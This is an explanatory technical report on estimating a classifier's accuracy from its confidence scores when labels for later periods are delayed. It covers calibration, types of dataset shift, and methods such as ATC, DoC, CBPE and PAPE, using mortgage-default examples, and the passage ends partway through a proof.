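# Classifier confidence as a sign of lower accuracy on data from other periods, and its limits

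## The problem and the terms

A classifier is a statistical model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. A mortgage lender can train one on old loans, whose outcomes are known, and use it to sort new loans into likely defaults and likely repayments. The lender won't know whether those predictions were right until long after making them. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) used American mortgages from 2005 or earlier for training and from 2007 to 2009 for testing. A loan counted as a default if the borrower fell 90 or more days behind within 24 months. By that definition, 1.3% of the loans made in 2004 defaulted, and 9.8% of those made in 2007. A lender scoring loans with such a model in 2007 would have had to wait until 2009 for the full set of outcomes, while new loans became less and less like the training data.

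Out-of-period data come from a time span that the training data do not cover (credit analysts say "out-of-time"). When the outcomes for such data are not yet known, one common check on a classifier is to measure how far its predicted probabilities lie from the decision threshold, the point where it switches from one class to the other. The reasoning is that predictions near the threshold are more often wrong, so a batch with many of them probably has lower accuracy. Whether this holds depends on conditions that need careful definition.

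### Labels that arrive late

The true class of a case is its label. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists everyday labels that come late: fraud after a dispute resolves, a diagnosis after the laboratory results, and a loan default months after the decision. The delays vary widely. In the card-fraud system that *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes, operators blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives longer delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud labels, presumably because disputes are settled later than cards are blocked, and 12 to 36 months for credit labels.

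Using the labels available so far is risky because a recent loan that has not defaulted may not have had time to. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 4.2 million mortgages in *Drift or Immaturity?*. They trained classifiers on labels that counted every default not yet observed as a repayment, and the classifiers underestimated the default rate of the six youngest yearly cohorts, with a median error of 59% to 66%. Nobody can tell from a young cohort's data alone whether its loans are safer or have just had less time to default.

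Late labels also keep the training data old. As Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaMIR*, a lender can train only on outcomes that have matured, which takes months or years from the start of the loan. According to *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), lenders usually build a default model on a fixed window of data and then use it with little change for an extended period. The three models in that study separated defaulters from other borrowers somewhat less well on later data. The loss can be larger, as in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-based GRU and LSTM for Loan Default Early Prediction* (2025), where models trained on 2018 loans did significantly worse on every metric at predicting 2022 defaults than models trained on 2019 loans. Across the other pairs of years, however, accuracy did not fall steadily as the gap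 between training and test years grew. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, which is a reason to look at its outputs.

### Probability, threshold, margin and confidence

A two-class classifier typically outputs one number for each case, the predicted probability *p* of the "positive" class (default, fraud, tumour). A separate rule turns *p* into a decision, and the value of *p* at which the decision switches is called the decision threshold. The default threshold is 0.5 in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, but *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a section of its manual, explains why this is often a poor choice. Doctors looking for tumours would rather order an unnecessary test than miss a cancer, so they want a much lower threshold. In an example with an insurer's costs, the best threshold is around 0.02.

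Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated the general rule of choosing the class with the lowest expected cost. For example, in the credit data used in scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. If *p* is the probability that the borrower is bad and correct decisions cost nothing, accepting has an expected cost of 5*p* and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Refusing is therefore cheaper when *p* exceeds 1/6, or about 0.17.

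The margin is the distance between *p* and the threshold. (It can also be a distance on the raw score from which *p* comes. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) takes the absolute margin of an X-ray classifier as one of its confidence scores.) Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts, so it equals *p* for a positive prediction and 1 − *p* for a negative one. At a threshold of 0.5 the predicted class is always the more probable of the two. Confidence is then the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is how *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) defines it, and

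confidence = 0.5 + |*p* − 0.5|.

Average confidence, the mean over a batch, is therefore 0.5 plus the mean margin, so the two quantities rise and fall by the same amount over time. For example, four loans with *p* at 0.9, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.1 have margins of 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.4. Their mean margin is 0.2375 and their average confidence is 0.7375.

In software, "confidence" can refer to different quantities. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited two models that choose among options written in ordinary language and found three formulas with that name. The first is the highest probability, as in this report. The second rescales the highest probability so that an even split gives 0. For two classes, this equals twice the margin, so a prediction with *p* = 0.9 has a confidence of 0.9 by the first formula and 0.8 by the second. The third uses entropy, a measure of how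 evenly the probability is spread over the options. With two classes, all three formulas rank predictions in the same order, but only the highest probability estimates the chance that the prediction is right.

At any threshold other than 0.5, margin and confidence can rank predictions differently. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) considers a binary classifier whose probabilities are accurate. If *p* is the predicted probability of the positive class, the chance that a prediction is right is *p* for a positive prediction and 1 − *p* for a negative one, whatever the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, this gives the following:

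| Predicted probability *p* | Prediction | Margin | Confidence (chance of being right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | negative | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 0.28 | negative | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.35 | positive | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.58 | positive | 0.28 | 0.58 |

The case at 0.28 is closer to the threshold than the case at 0.35, but its prediction is about twice as likely to be right. The cases at 0.02 and 0.58 have equal margins but very different chances of being right. The classifier is working as intended, because whoever set the threshold at 0.3 accepted many false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, and the positive predictions between 0.3 and 0.5 are mostly false alarms. But a monitor that uses a small margin as a sign of error will flag the wrong cases. One that takes the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* will record 0.65 for the case at 0.35, which is the probability of the class that the classifier did not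 predict.

### Calibration and reference data

The last column of the table holds only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 28% of all cases with *p* = 0.28 turn out positive, and likewise for every other value. In terms of confidence, predictions with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that the two versions are not quite equivalent even with two classes. Suppose that 90% of the cases at *p* = 0.8 and 30% of those at *p* = 0.2 are positive, and that the two groups are equally large. At a threshold of 0.5, the predictions are right 90% and 70% of the time, or 80% overall, which matches their confidence of 0.8 although neither probability is correct. If the threshold is raised to 0.85, confidence and accuracy no longer match, because the first group becomes negative predictions with a confidence of 0.2 and an accuracy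 of 10%.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, an analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, as Brom and Weigang stress, and implies nothing about any single one. It is also a weak requirement. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every input on a problem with two equally common classes. This classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its output gives no information about which class an input belongs to.

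Checking calibration requires labels. Reference data are labelled cases kept out of training, because a classifier tends to do better on cases it has trained on. The operator of a monitor uses them to check or correct the calibration and to record the normal average confidence before the classifier is used on unlabelled data. Reference data must also be old enough for their labels to be known. With a 24-month definition of default, the newest usable loans are already two years old.

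### Three ways the data can change

A classifier calibrated on its reference data may not be calibrated on next year's cases, and how it fails depends on what has changed. Here, *x* stands for the inputs and *y* for the label. The examples below follow Kivimäki and colleagues.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), while the probability of each label given the input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, a model that diagnoses a disease from symptoms may be trained on an unrepresentative group of patients and then used on the whole population. The mix of symptoms will differ, but any given set of symptoms will indicate the disease with the same probability as before.

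Label shift is a change in how common each class is, *p*(*y*), without a change in the distribution of inputs within each class, *p*(*x*|*y*). During an epidemic, for example, more people have the disease, but its symptoms stay the same. If a set of symptoms is 20 times as common among the sick as among the healthy, someone with those symptoms has a 17% chance of having the disease when 1% of people have it, and a 69% chance when 10% do. A classifier trained before the epidemic, when the rate was 1%, will still output 17% when the rate is 10%.

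In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels, *p*(*y*|*x*), changes. Fraud is the standard example, because fraudsters adapt. Once they learn to imitate ordinary purchases, a transaction that looks ordinary is no longer almost certainly legitimate, even if the overall mix of transactions looks the same.

Real changes tend to combine more than one kind of shift. The rise in defaults in Tan's mortgages, from 1.3% to 9.8%, could come from lenders accepting riskier borrowers (covariate shift) or from borrowers with the same records defaulting more often in a worse economy (concept shift), and very likely from both. Unlabelled data cannot always show which kind of shift occurred. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that the same unlabelled inputs can be consistent with one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift,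 so every estimate of accuracy without labels depends on an assumption about the shift.

### Which predictions are wrong, and how many

A lender with 10,000 scored applications and no outcomes may want to know which ones to pass to a human underwriter and whether the model has become bad enough to replace. The model's confidence can help with both, but the two uses have different requirements.

Only the order of confidence scores matters for picking out individual errors. Wrong predictions should have lower confidence than right ones, and this report uses "error ranking" for how well the scores meet that aim. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) lists "failure prediction" and "misclassification detection" among the names for the task. The standard measure is the failure AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has lower confidence than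 a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance level. Good ranking is useful when the user can withhold the least confident cases. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier with about 95% accuracy overall that reaches 99.5% on the 80% of images where it is most confident.

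Estimating the accuracy of a whole batch depends on the level of confidence. The simplest estimate is average confidence, which is unaffected by how the predictions rank by confidence. Randomly shuffling the confidence values among the predictions in a batch destroys the ranking but leaves the average unchanged.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, warn against confusing a model's accuracy with the accuracy of the mechanism that flags its errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 80 predictions at 90% confidence and 20 at 60%, and a reviewer checks everything below 70%. The expected number of errors is 8 in each group, so the model's expected accuracy is 84%. The flagging rule treats the first group as right and the second as wrong. Its expected accuracy is 80%, because it correctly passes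 72 right predictions and flags 8 wrong ones. The reviewer misses the other 8 expected errors, despite the perfect calibration, because they are in the high-confidence group.

A confidence score can be good for estimating a batch's accuracy but bad for separating right predictions from wrong ones, or the reverse. If every prediction in a batch gets the batch's true accuracy as its confidence, the average is exact but the ranking is useless. Galil and colleagues compare two imaginary models for the stock market, each choosing among three outcomes. Model A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95, so its calibration error is 0 and its failure AUROC is 0.5. Model B is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its failure AUROC is a perfect 1, and an investor who ignored every prediction at 0.4 would never lose money on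 the rest. Its calibration error is 0.4, yet its average confidence is 0.48, only eight points above its true accuracy, because underconfidence on the right predictions largely cancels overconfidence on the wrong ones. Badly miscalibrated scores can therefore, by luck, give a good estimate of a batch's accuracy.

Repairing calibration therefore need not repair the ranking. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) simulates two models whose confidences differ only by a shift, so that they have the same failure AUROC but different calibration errors. It argues that rescaling methods such as temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant, do not affect error detection. This is true of temperature scaling with two classes and a threshold of 0.5, because the division cannot change the order of the confidences. The order can change when there are more classes,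 and Galil and colleagues found that, across 523 classifiers of everyday images, temperature scaling mostly improved the ranking. The effect of other calibration methods is disputed. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) cites a claim by Zhu and colleagues that most of them harm error detection, but argues that suitable ones help on certain tasks.

The two questions can also have different answers outside toy examples. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), the most accurate of four baseline methods had an accuracy of 0.767 but a failure AUROC of only 0.584 with its predictions ranked by entropy. Brom and Weigang audited two models, and they cite a test by Fadli and colleagues of one of them on Indonesian regional languages. Calibration error did not grow in that test, but the model's confidence scores ranked its errors less well.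 Average confidence would have estimated accuracy about as well as before, but a reviewer working through the least confident answers would have found fewer of the mistakes.

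## How confidence becomes an estimate of accuracy, and when the estimate is right

Several methods estimate a batch's accuracy, or at least raise an alarm about it, by comparing confidence scores on the reference data with confidence scores on the new batch. They can give quite different answers from the same scores. As an example, take a lender's classifier with a decision threshold of 0.5 and only five levels of confidence:

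| Confidence | Share of reference loans | Share of later loans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.85 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.65 | 6% | 12% |
| 0.55 | 4% | 8% |

On the reference loans the classifier is calibrated, so 5% of its predictions with 0.95 confidence are wrong, 15% of those with 0.85 confidence are wrong, and so on. Its accuracy on these loans is 87.6%. In the later period, fewer loans are at the top confidence level and more are at every other level, and nobody knows yet how many of the later predictions are right.

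### Alarms on the share of cases near the threshold

Margin density is the share of cases whose predicted probability lies within a chosen distance of the threshold. Sethi and Kantardzic proposed an alarm based on changes in it, and Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021) explains the procedure. The operator divides the labelled reference data into *k* equal parts, trains a classifier on all parts but one, and records the margin density on the part left out. Repeating this for every part gives *k* values, from which the operator calculates a mean and a standard deviation. The alarm goes off when the margin density of a new batch differs from the mean by more than *S* standard deviations, a limit the operator chooses. In Menelaus, an open-source library with a version of this alarm, the defaults are ten parts and *S* = 2. After an alarm, the operator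 collects a set number of labelled cases.

In the example, the margin extends 0.2 on either side of the threshold, so the margin density is the share of loans with confidence below 0.7. It is 10% in the reference data and 20% later. If each of the ten parts holds 400 loans, the density varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so with *S* = 2 the alarm goes off below 7% or above 13%. The later density of 20% is far outside that range.

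The alarm does not indicate how much accuracy has changed, and its range depends on sample sizes that have nothing to do with the classifier. A new batch of only 100 loans would fall outside 7% to 13% about one time in four even if the population had not changed. With parts of 40,000 loans, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.15 points, and the alarm goes off at a change of 0.3 points. Even if the loans behind that change had all moved from certainty to the threshold, average confidence would have fallen by only 0.15 points. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs also describes a version that uses a chi-square test, a standard test for differences in proportions, but considers the range of *S* standard deviations a better guide to which changes matter in practice. Large samples make both methods oversensitive.

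A change in scores far from the threshold can alter the chance that a prediction is right, even though it does not alter the predicted class, which is the reason given for looking only near the threshold. If the scores are calibrated, a loan whose predicted probability of default rises from 0.05 to 0.25 is still predicted to be repaid, but that prediction is five times as likely to be wrong. In the example, moving 20% of the reference loans from a confidence of 0.95 to 0.75 would lower accuracy by four points and leave the margin density at exactly 10%.

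### Average confidence

Average confidence takes every score into account. On the reference loans it is

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.06 × 0.65 + 0.04 × 0.55 = 0.876,

and the same sum with the later shares gives 0.827. The estimate is therefore that accuracy has fallen from 87.6% to 82.7%.

This estimate is right on average if the classifier is calibrated on the new data. In their study of average confidence, Kivimäki and colleagues prove this with Bayes' rule, but simple counting is enough:

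1. Sort all the cases of the new period by confidence, and let *w*(*s*) be the share with confidence *s*.
2. If the classifier is calibrated on the new data, a fraction *s* of the predictions with confidence *s* are right. Right predictions with confidence *s* therefore make up *w*(*s*) × *s* of all cases.
3. Adding up *w*(*s*) × *s* over all levels gives the share of right predictions, which is the accuracy. The same sum is also the mean confidence, so the two are equal.
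4. A batch drawn at random from the period has, on average, the same mean confidence as the whole period. The batch's average confidence is therefore an unbiased estimate of the classifier's accuracy in the period.

The estimate also varies less in larger batches. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the mean of *n* independent scores is at most 1/(4*n*). For a batch of 500, the standard deviation is therefore at most 2.2 points. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.6 points because most of the scores are close together.

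The proof holds for any kind of shift, including changes in the inputs, the class frequencies and the relation between inputs and classes, as long as the classifier is calibrated after the shift. However, checking calibration requires labels from the new period.

### An interval for the batch

Even with perfect calibration, the share of right predictions in a particular batch depends partly on chance. Kivimäki and colleagues treat each prediction as a coin toss whose probability of coming up "right" equals the confidence, *s*. The number of right predictions then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which extends the binomial distribution to coins with unequal probabilities. Its mean is the sum of the confidences, and its variance is the sum of *s*(1 − *s*) over all predictions. Calculating the chance of exactly 400 right predictions out of 500 by listing every possible set of 400 would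 take far too long, but an algorithm based on the fast Fourier transform computes the whole distribution almost instantly. The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the distribution at each end.

For 500 later loans in the proportions of the example, the expected number of correct predictions is 413.5, with a standard deviation of 7.9. The interval runs from about 398 to 429, or from 79.6% to 85.8%. The reference accuracy of 87.6% is above this interval, so a batch with these scores would rarely be that accurate. For 100 loans, the interval is roughly 76% to 90%, so an accuracy of 87.6% would not be unusual.

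The width of this interval depends on the scores in the batch. Software from NannyML, a monitoring company where two of the paper's authors work, had used a band whose width depended only on the reference labels and the batch size. In simulations, that band was far too wide, while the Poisson binomial interval contained the batch's accuracy about as often as it should.

These simulations drew each outcome independently, as the formula assumes. Outcomes for loans from the same period may not be independent, because a recession can make many borrowers default together. If the correctness of any two predictions has a correlation of only 0.02, the standard deviation for the 500 loans is more than three times what the formula gives, and the interval is far too narrow. The interval also leaves out any error in the confidences themselves, which Kivimäki and colleagues list among the remaining sources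 of uncertainty, along with wrong labels in the reference data.

### Difference of confidences

Many classifiers are overconfident even on their reference data. Suppose the lender's classifier gave the same scores as before but was right on only 84% of the reference loans. Its average confidence on the later loans would still be 82.7%. Using that as the estimate of accuracy suggests that accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, although average confidence fell by nearly five.

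Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that average confidence overestimated the accuracy of image classifiers on new data, and proposed using the change in average confidence instead. Their difference of confidences (DoC) is the average confidence on the reference data minus the average on the new data, here 4.9 points. The simplest version subtracts DoC from the reference accuracy. This gives 87.6 − 4.9 = 82.7% for the calibrated classifier, the same as its average confidence on the new data, and 84 − 4.9 = 79.1% for the overconfident one.

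The subtraction is exact if the classifier is overconfident by the same amount in both periods. Let *g*₀ be the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the reference data, and *g*₁ the gap on the new data. Average confidence is off by *g*₁ and the corrected estimate by *g*₁ − *g*₀, so the correction helps when the two gaps have the same sign and *g*₁ is more than half the size of *g*₀. Kivimäki and colleagues write that the correction can help only if the gap grows, but this condition is too strict. If overconfidence shrinks from 4 points to 3, average confidence is off by 3 points and the corrected estimate by only 1. The correction makes the estimate worse if the classifier becomes nearly calibrated, or if overconfidence turns into underconfidence.

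Guillory and colleagues also estimate, in another version of their method, how much accuracy is lost for each point of lost confidence. They artificially altered labelled images, for instance by blurring them, measured how far confidence and accuracy fell for each kind of alteration, and fitted a straight line to the results. If the line gave two points of lost accuracy for each point of lost confidence, the 4.9 points in the example would become 9.8, and the estimate for the overconfident classifier would be 74.2%. This version allows overconfidence to grow as the data move further from the reference data.

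The line is useful only if the real change resembles the artificial ones, and loan applications have no obvious equivalent of blurring an image. A lender could instead fit the line to earlier periods whose outcomes are known, but would have only a handful of points, perhaps none from a recession.

### Average thresholded confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the share of cases below a confidence threshold instead of the mean confidence. The operator sets the threshold so that the share of reference cases below it equals the error rate on the reference data. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

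For the calibrated classifier, the reference error rate is 12.4%. The two lowest levels contain 10% of the reference loans, so the cut must take in another 2.4%, or 24% of the loans in the 0.75 group. This requires the scores in that group to vary around 0.75, and to do so in the same way in both periods. Among the later loans, the two lowest levels contain 20%, and 24% of the 0.75 group adds 3.6%. The estimated error rate is therefore 23.6%, and the estimated accuracy is 76.4%.

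If the classifier is still calibrated, its true accuracy is 82.7% and ATC's estimate is 6.3 points too low. ATC counts every prediction below the cut as wrong and every prediction above it as right. The cut is chosen so that the two kinds of mistake balance on the reference data, where 7.9 of every 100 loans are below the cut with right predictions and 7.9 are above it with wrong ones. For later loans, these figures are 14.9 and 8.6, which accounts for the 6.3-point gap. Kivimäki and colleagues found the same downward bias in simulations with calibrated scores, and it grew with the size of the shift.

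ATC can still be right where average confidence is wrong. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proves this for an artificial problem with two inputs. One input always indicates the true class, the other usually does but is sometimes misleading, and the classifier uses both. Only the share of misleading cases changes between the periods. All the errors, and all the scores below the cut, come from misleading cases. Suppose that 10% of the reference cases are misleading and that the classifier gets 40% of those wrong. The error rate is then 4%, so the cut is set to put 4% of all cases below it, which is 40% of the misleading ones. If 30% of later cases are misleading, the error rate and the share below the cut both rise to 12%. The argument doesn't require calibrated confidence, so the estimate is right even for a badly overconfident classifier. The argument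 fails if other things change as well. For instance, if the reliable input has a narrower range in the new data, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

ATC uses only the order of the scores, so temperature scaling makes no difference to its estimate for a two-class classifier with a threshold of 0.5. But the scores must take many different values. If every loan in the example had exactly one of the five confidence levels, no cut would have 12.4% of the reference loans below it. A cut just under 0.75 would have 10% below it and give an estimate of 80% for the later loans, while a cut just above 0.75 would have 20% below it and give an estimate of 65%. Kivimäki and colleagues suspect that such coarse scores explain the very large errors of ATC with nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose scores are the vote shares of a few similar cases.

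For the overconfident classifier with a reference accuracy of 84%, the cut includes 60% of the 0.75 group, and ATC gives an estimated accuracy of 71% on the later loans, compared with 82.7% from average confidence and 79.1% from the simple version of DoC. The scores alone are not enough to tell which estimate is closest, because that depends on how the overconfidence has changed. Judging that change requires labels or knowledge of the lending market.

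### Filling in an expected confusion matrix

Accuracy can be a poor summary when one class is rare or one kind of error is much worse than the other. A lender whose borrowers default 2% of the time could be 98% accurate by predicting that everyone will repay. More useful measures come from the confusion matrix, which counts right and wrong predictions separately for each class. Kivimäki and colleagues' *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* describes confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which calculates the expected counts from calibrated scores.

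Take 1,000 later loans in the proportions of the example, and suppose that the classifier predicts default for 200 of them. Of these, 20 have a confidence of 0.95, 30 have 0.85, and 50 each have 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. The expected number of true defaults among them is the sum of their confidences:

20 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.85 + 50 × (0.75 + 0.65 + 0.55) = 142.

The other 58 are expected false alarms. The same sum over the 800 predicted repayments gives 685 correct predictions and 115 missed defaults.

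| | Defaults | Repays |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default | 142 | 58 |
| Predicted repayment | 115 | 685 |

The expected accuracy is (142 + 685)/1,000 = 82.7%, which equals the average confidence. Precision, the share of predicted defaults that are real, is 142/200 = 71%. Recall, the share of real defaults that the classifier catches, is about 142/257, or 55%. F1, which combines precision and recall in one number, is about 62%. A lender who saw only the accuracy would not know that the classifier misses almost half of the defaults.

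Recall and F1 need care because the number of real defaults is uncertain and the average of a ratio does not always equal the ratio of the averages. CBPE can compute the full distribution of either measure, and so an interval, by going through every possible pair of counts (defaults caught and defaults missed) and multiplying their probabilities. For large batches, the ratio of the averages is good enough. In simulations, its average error was already below 0.001 for batches of 100.

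Small errors in calibration can affect recall more than accuracy. In the example, 380 of the predicted repayments have a confidence of 0.95, which implies 19 missed defaults. If 10% of those borrowers default instead of 5%, the classifier misses another 19 defaults. Accuracy falls by 1.9 points, but recall falls by 3.9 points, from 55.3% to 51.4%.

### Why calibration on old data is not enough

A classifier calibrated on its reference data can lose its calibration even when only the mix of inputs changes, as in covariate shift.

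Suppose a group of loans all have a predicted default probability of 0.8. Half are type A, of which 90% default, and half are type B, of which 70% default. Overall, 80% of the group defaults, so the score is calibrated. In the next period, only type B loans arrive. Each type still defaults at the same rate, so this is pure covariate shift, but predictions of default made with a confidence of 0.8 are now right only 70% of the time.

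None of the methods described so far would detect this problem. Every score is 0.8 before and after, so average confidence stays at 80%, the difference of confidences is zero, and the share of scores below any threshold stays the same. The margin density and the CBPE estimates do not change either. The information needed to detect the problem is in the inputs, but once set up, all these methods use only the scores.

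Calibration describes all the cases with a given score taken together, whereas covariate shift preserves the probability of each label for a given *input*. If the classifier gave type A a score of 0.9 and type B a score of 0.7, it would stay calibrated under any mix of the two. In general, a classifier stays calibrated under any covariate shift within the range of its reference data if it outputs the true probability for every input, which few classifiers come close to doing.

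Multicalibration is a less demanding requirement. A multicalibrated classifier stays calibrated when its cases are reweighted in any of a chosen family of ways, such as counting only type B. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) prove that if the family includes the reweighting that turns the old mix of inputs into the new one, the calibration error on the new data is no larger than the multicalibration error on the old data. If the family contains only an approximation of that reweighting, the limit rises by the average error of the approximate weights. But the builder must prepare the classifier in advance for every mix that might arrive, which can take a lot of computation and may change the classifier's predictions.

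### Recalibrating for the mix that arrived

Białek and colleagues propose a method that waits for the new data and recalibrates for that mix alone. They call it Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation, or PAPE. Suppose that the reference data contain 500 loans of each type, and that 1,000 new loans arrive, all of type B. PAPE then works as follows:

1. Pool the reference and new loans, and train a second classifier to estimate, from the inputs, the probability *h* that a loan is new. No default outcomes are needed for this. Of the 1,500 type B loans in the pool, 1,000 are new, so *h* is 2/3 for type B. For type A it is 0.
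2. Give each reference loan the weight (*n*₀/*n*₁) × *h*/(1 − *h*), where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of reference and new loans. This weight estimates the density ratio, or how many times as common such a loan is in the new data as in the reference data. Type B gets a weight of 2 and type A a weight of 0.
3. Fit a calibration map from the classifier's score to the actual outcome on the reference loans, counting each loan according to its weight. At a score of 0.8, the 350 defaults among the 500 type B loans count double, as do the other 150. The recalibrated value is 700/1,000 = 0.7.
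4. Apply the map to the scores of the new loans and fill in the expected confusion matrix as in CBPE. The estimated accuracy is 70%, which is correct.

PAPE uses the recalibrated scores only to estimate accuracy, so the classifier's own predictions do not change. It also does not help find individual errors. If one new loan in five were of type A, the map would turn 0.8 into 0.74 for every loan in the group. That is the right average, but a reviewer still could not tell from the score which loans were of type B.

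Importance weighting is a simpler alternative that applies the same weights directly to the right and wrong predictions in the reference data. It also gives 70% in the example. Białek and colleagues expect PAPE to be steadier on small samples because it averages probabilities, while importance weighting averages outcomes that are each 0 or 1. In their tests on American census records, PAPE's estimates were closer to the truth than those of importance weighting or CBPE.

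### How wrong the estimate can be

Recalibration is never perfect, but Białek and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated accuracy is at most α, the calibration error that remains. At each score *v*, the recalibrated probability *c*(*v*) may differ from *r*(*v*), the true share of positive cases in the new data. The error α is the average size of this gap, weighted by how common each score is.

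The proof compares the estimated and true chances that each prediction is right. For a positive prediction with score *v*, these are *c*(*v*) and *r*(*v*). For a negative prediction, they are 1 − *c*(*v*) and 1 − *r*(*v*). In both cases they differ by the size of the gap. The error in the estimated accuracy is the weighted sum of these differences across the batch. It is largest when they all have the same sign, and its size is then α. For example, if the map is 10 points off for half of the new cases and exact for the rest, α is 5 points, and the estimated accuracy is at most 5 points off.

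This argument holds however the map was fitted, so it also covers CBPE and average confidence. Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets with real shifts. On shifted data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform, the classifier was right 58.6% of the time, but CBPE estimated around 90%. The estimate was off by 31.6 points and the calibration error was 31.9, so nearly all the gaps must have been in the same direction. On shifted data about American colleges, the calibration error was 3.5 points, but the gaps almost cancelled, and the average estimate was within 0.05 points of the true accuracy.

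The limit applies to measures that average a value between 0 and 1 over all cases. Białek and colleagues note that it does not cover F1. They include precision, but precision is an average over positive predictions only, so the calibration error has to be measured on those predictions alone. If 10% of predictions are positive and the map is 20 points off for all of them but exact elsewhere, the overall calibration error α is 2 points, but the precision estimate is off by 20. In the ASSISTments test, the precision estimate was off by 37.5 points, more than the overall calibration error.

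The limit helps explain where errors come from, but an operator cannot calculate it, because computing α requires labels from the new period. The operator can still judge whether the conditions for good recalibration hold. PAPE needs enough labelled reference data to estimate the weights, and the amount needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. It also assumes that the probability of each label for a given input has not changed, which unlabelled data cannot confirm. In the epidemic described earlier, the chance that people with a certain set of symptoms had the disease rose from 17% to 69%. Giving more weight to reference patients with those symptoms would not help, since only 17% of them were ill.

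The new inputs must also lie within the range of the reference data. If a third type of loan, C, appears for the first time, no weighting of the reference loans can represent it, and the map has no data from which to estimate C's default rate. This problem is especially likely with out-of-period data when one of the inputs changes over time. If interest rates were 5% throughout the reference period and 7% in the new one, the second classifier could separate old loans from new ones by the interest rate alone. Every reference loan would then have a weight near zero, even if the borrowers were just like those of the earlier period. Leaving out the interest rate would restore the overlap, but the estimate would then depend on the assumption that higher rates do not make the same borrowers default more often.

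## Why confidence can stay high while accuracy falls

A classifier computes its confidence from the inputs alone. If cases from a new period have the same mix of inputs as the reference data, they get the same mix of scores, whatever their true labels are.

In the five-level example, 60% of the lender's reference loans have a confidence of 0.95. Suppose that the next period brings the same mix of applications, but borrowers with good records have started to lose their jobs, and predictions at 0.95 are now right only 80% of the time. This lowers accuracy by 0.60 × 15 = 9 points, from 87.6% to 78.6%, but average confidence stays at 87.6%. The difference of confidences is zero, the margin density is still 10%, and ATC still estimates an error rate of 12.4%. Recalibration with PAPE doesn't help either, because its second classifier finds no difference between old and new loans and gives every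 reference loan the same weight. A larger batch would reduce the random variation in the estimates but not the 9-point error.

Accuracy can fall even when the overall frequency of each label stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) constructs such a case with a numerical target. It draws two inputs from the same bell curve and sets the target to *x*₁²*x*₂ plus noise in the first period and *x*₁*x*₂² plus noise in the second. The inputs have swapped roles, so a model trained on the first period predicts incorrectly in the second. But a standard test on 50,000 samples found no difference in the distribution of inputs or targets. The change appeared only in a second model, which had to be trained on the new targets.

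### What unlabelled data leave open

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proves a general version of this limit. Imagine an analyst who knows the full joint distribution of inputs and labels in the old period, and the exact distribution of inputs in the new one. By the paper's Proposition 1, this knowledge determines the accuracy of every possible classifier on the new data if and only if it determines the new relation between inputs and labels, *p*(*y*|*x*). One direction is easy, since anyone who knows *p*(*y*|*x*) can work out the chance that each prediction is right and take the average. The other direction, for two classes, goes as follows:

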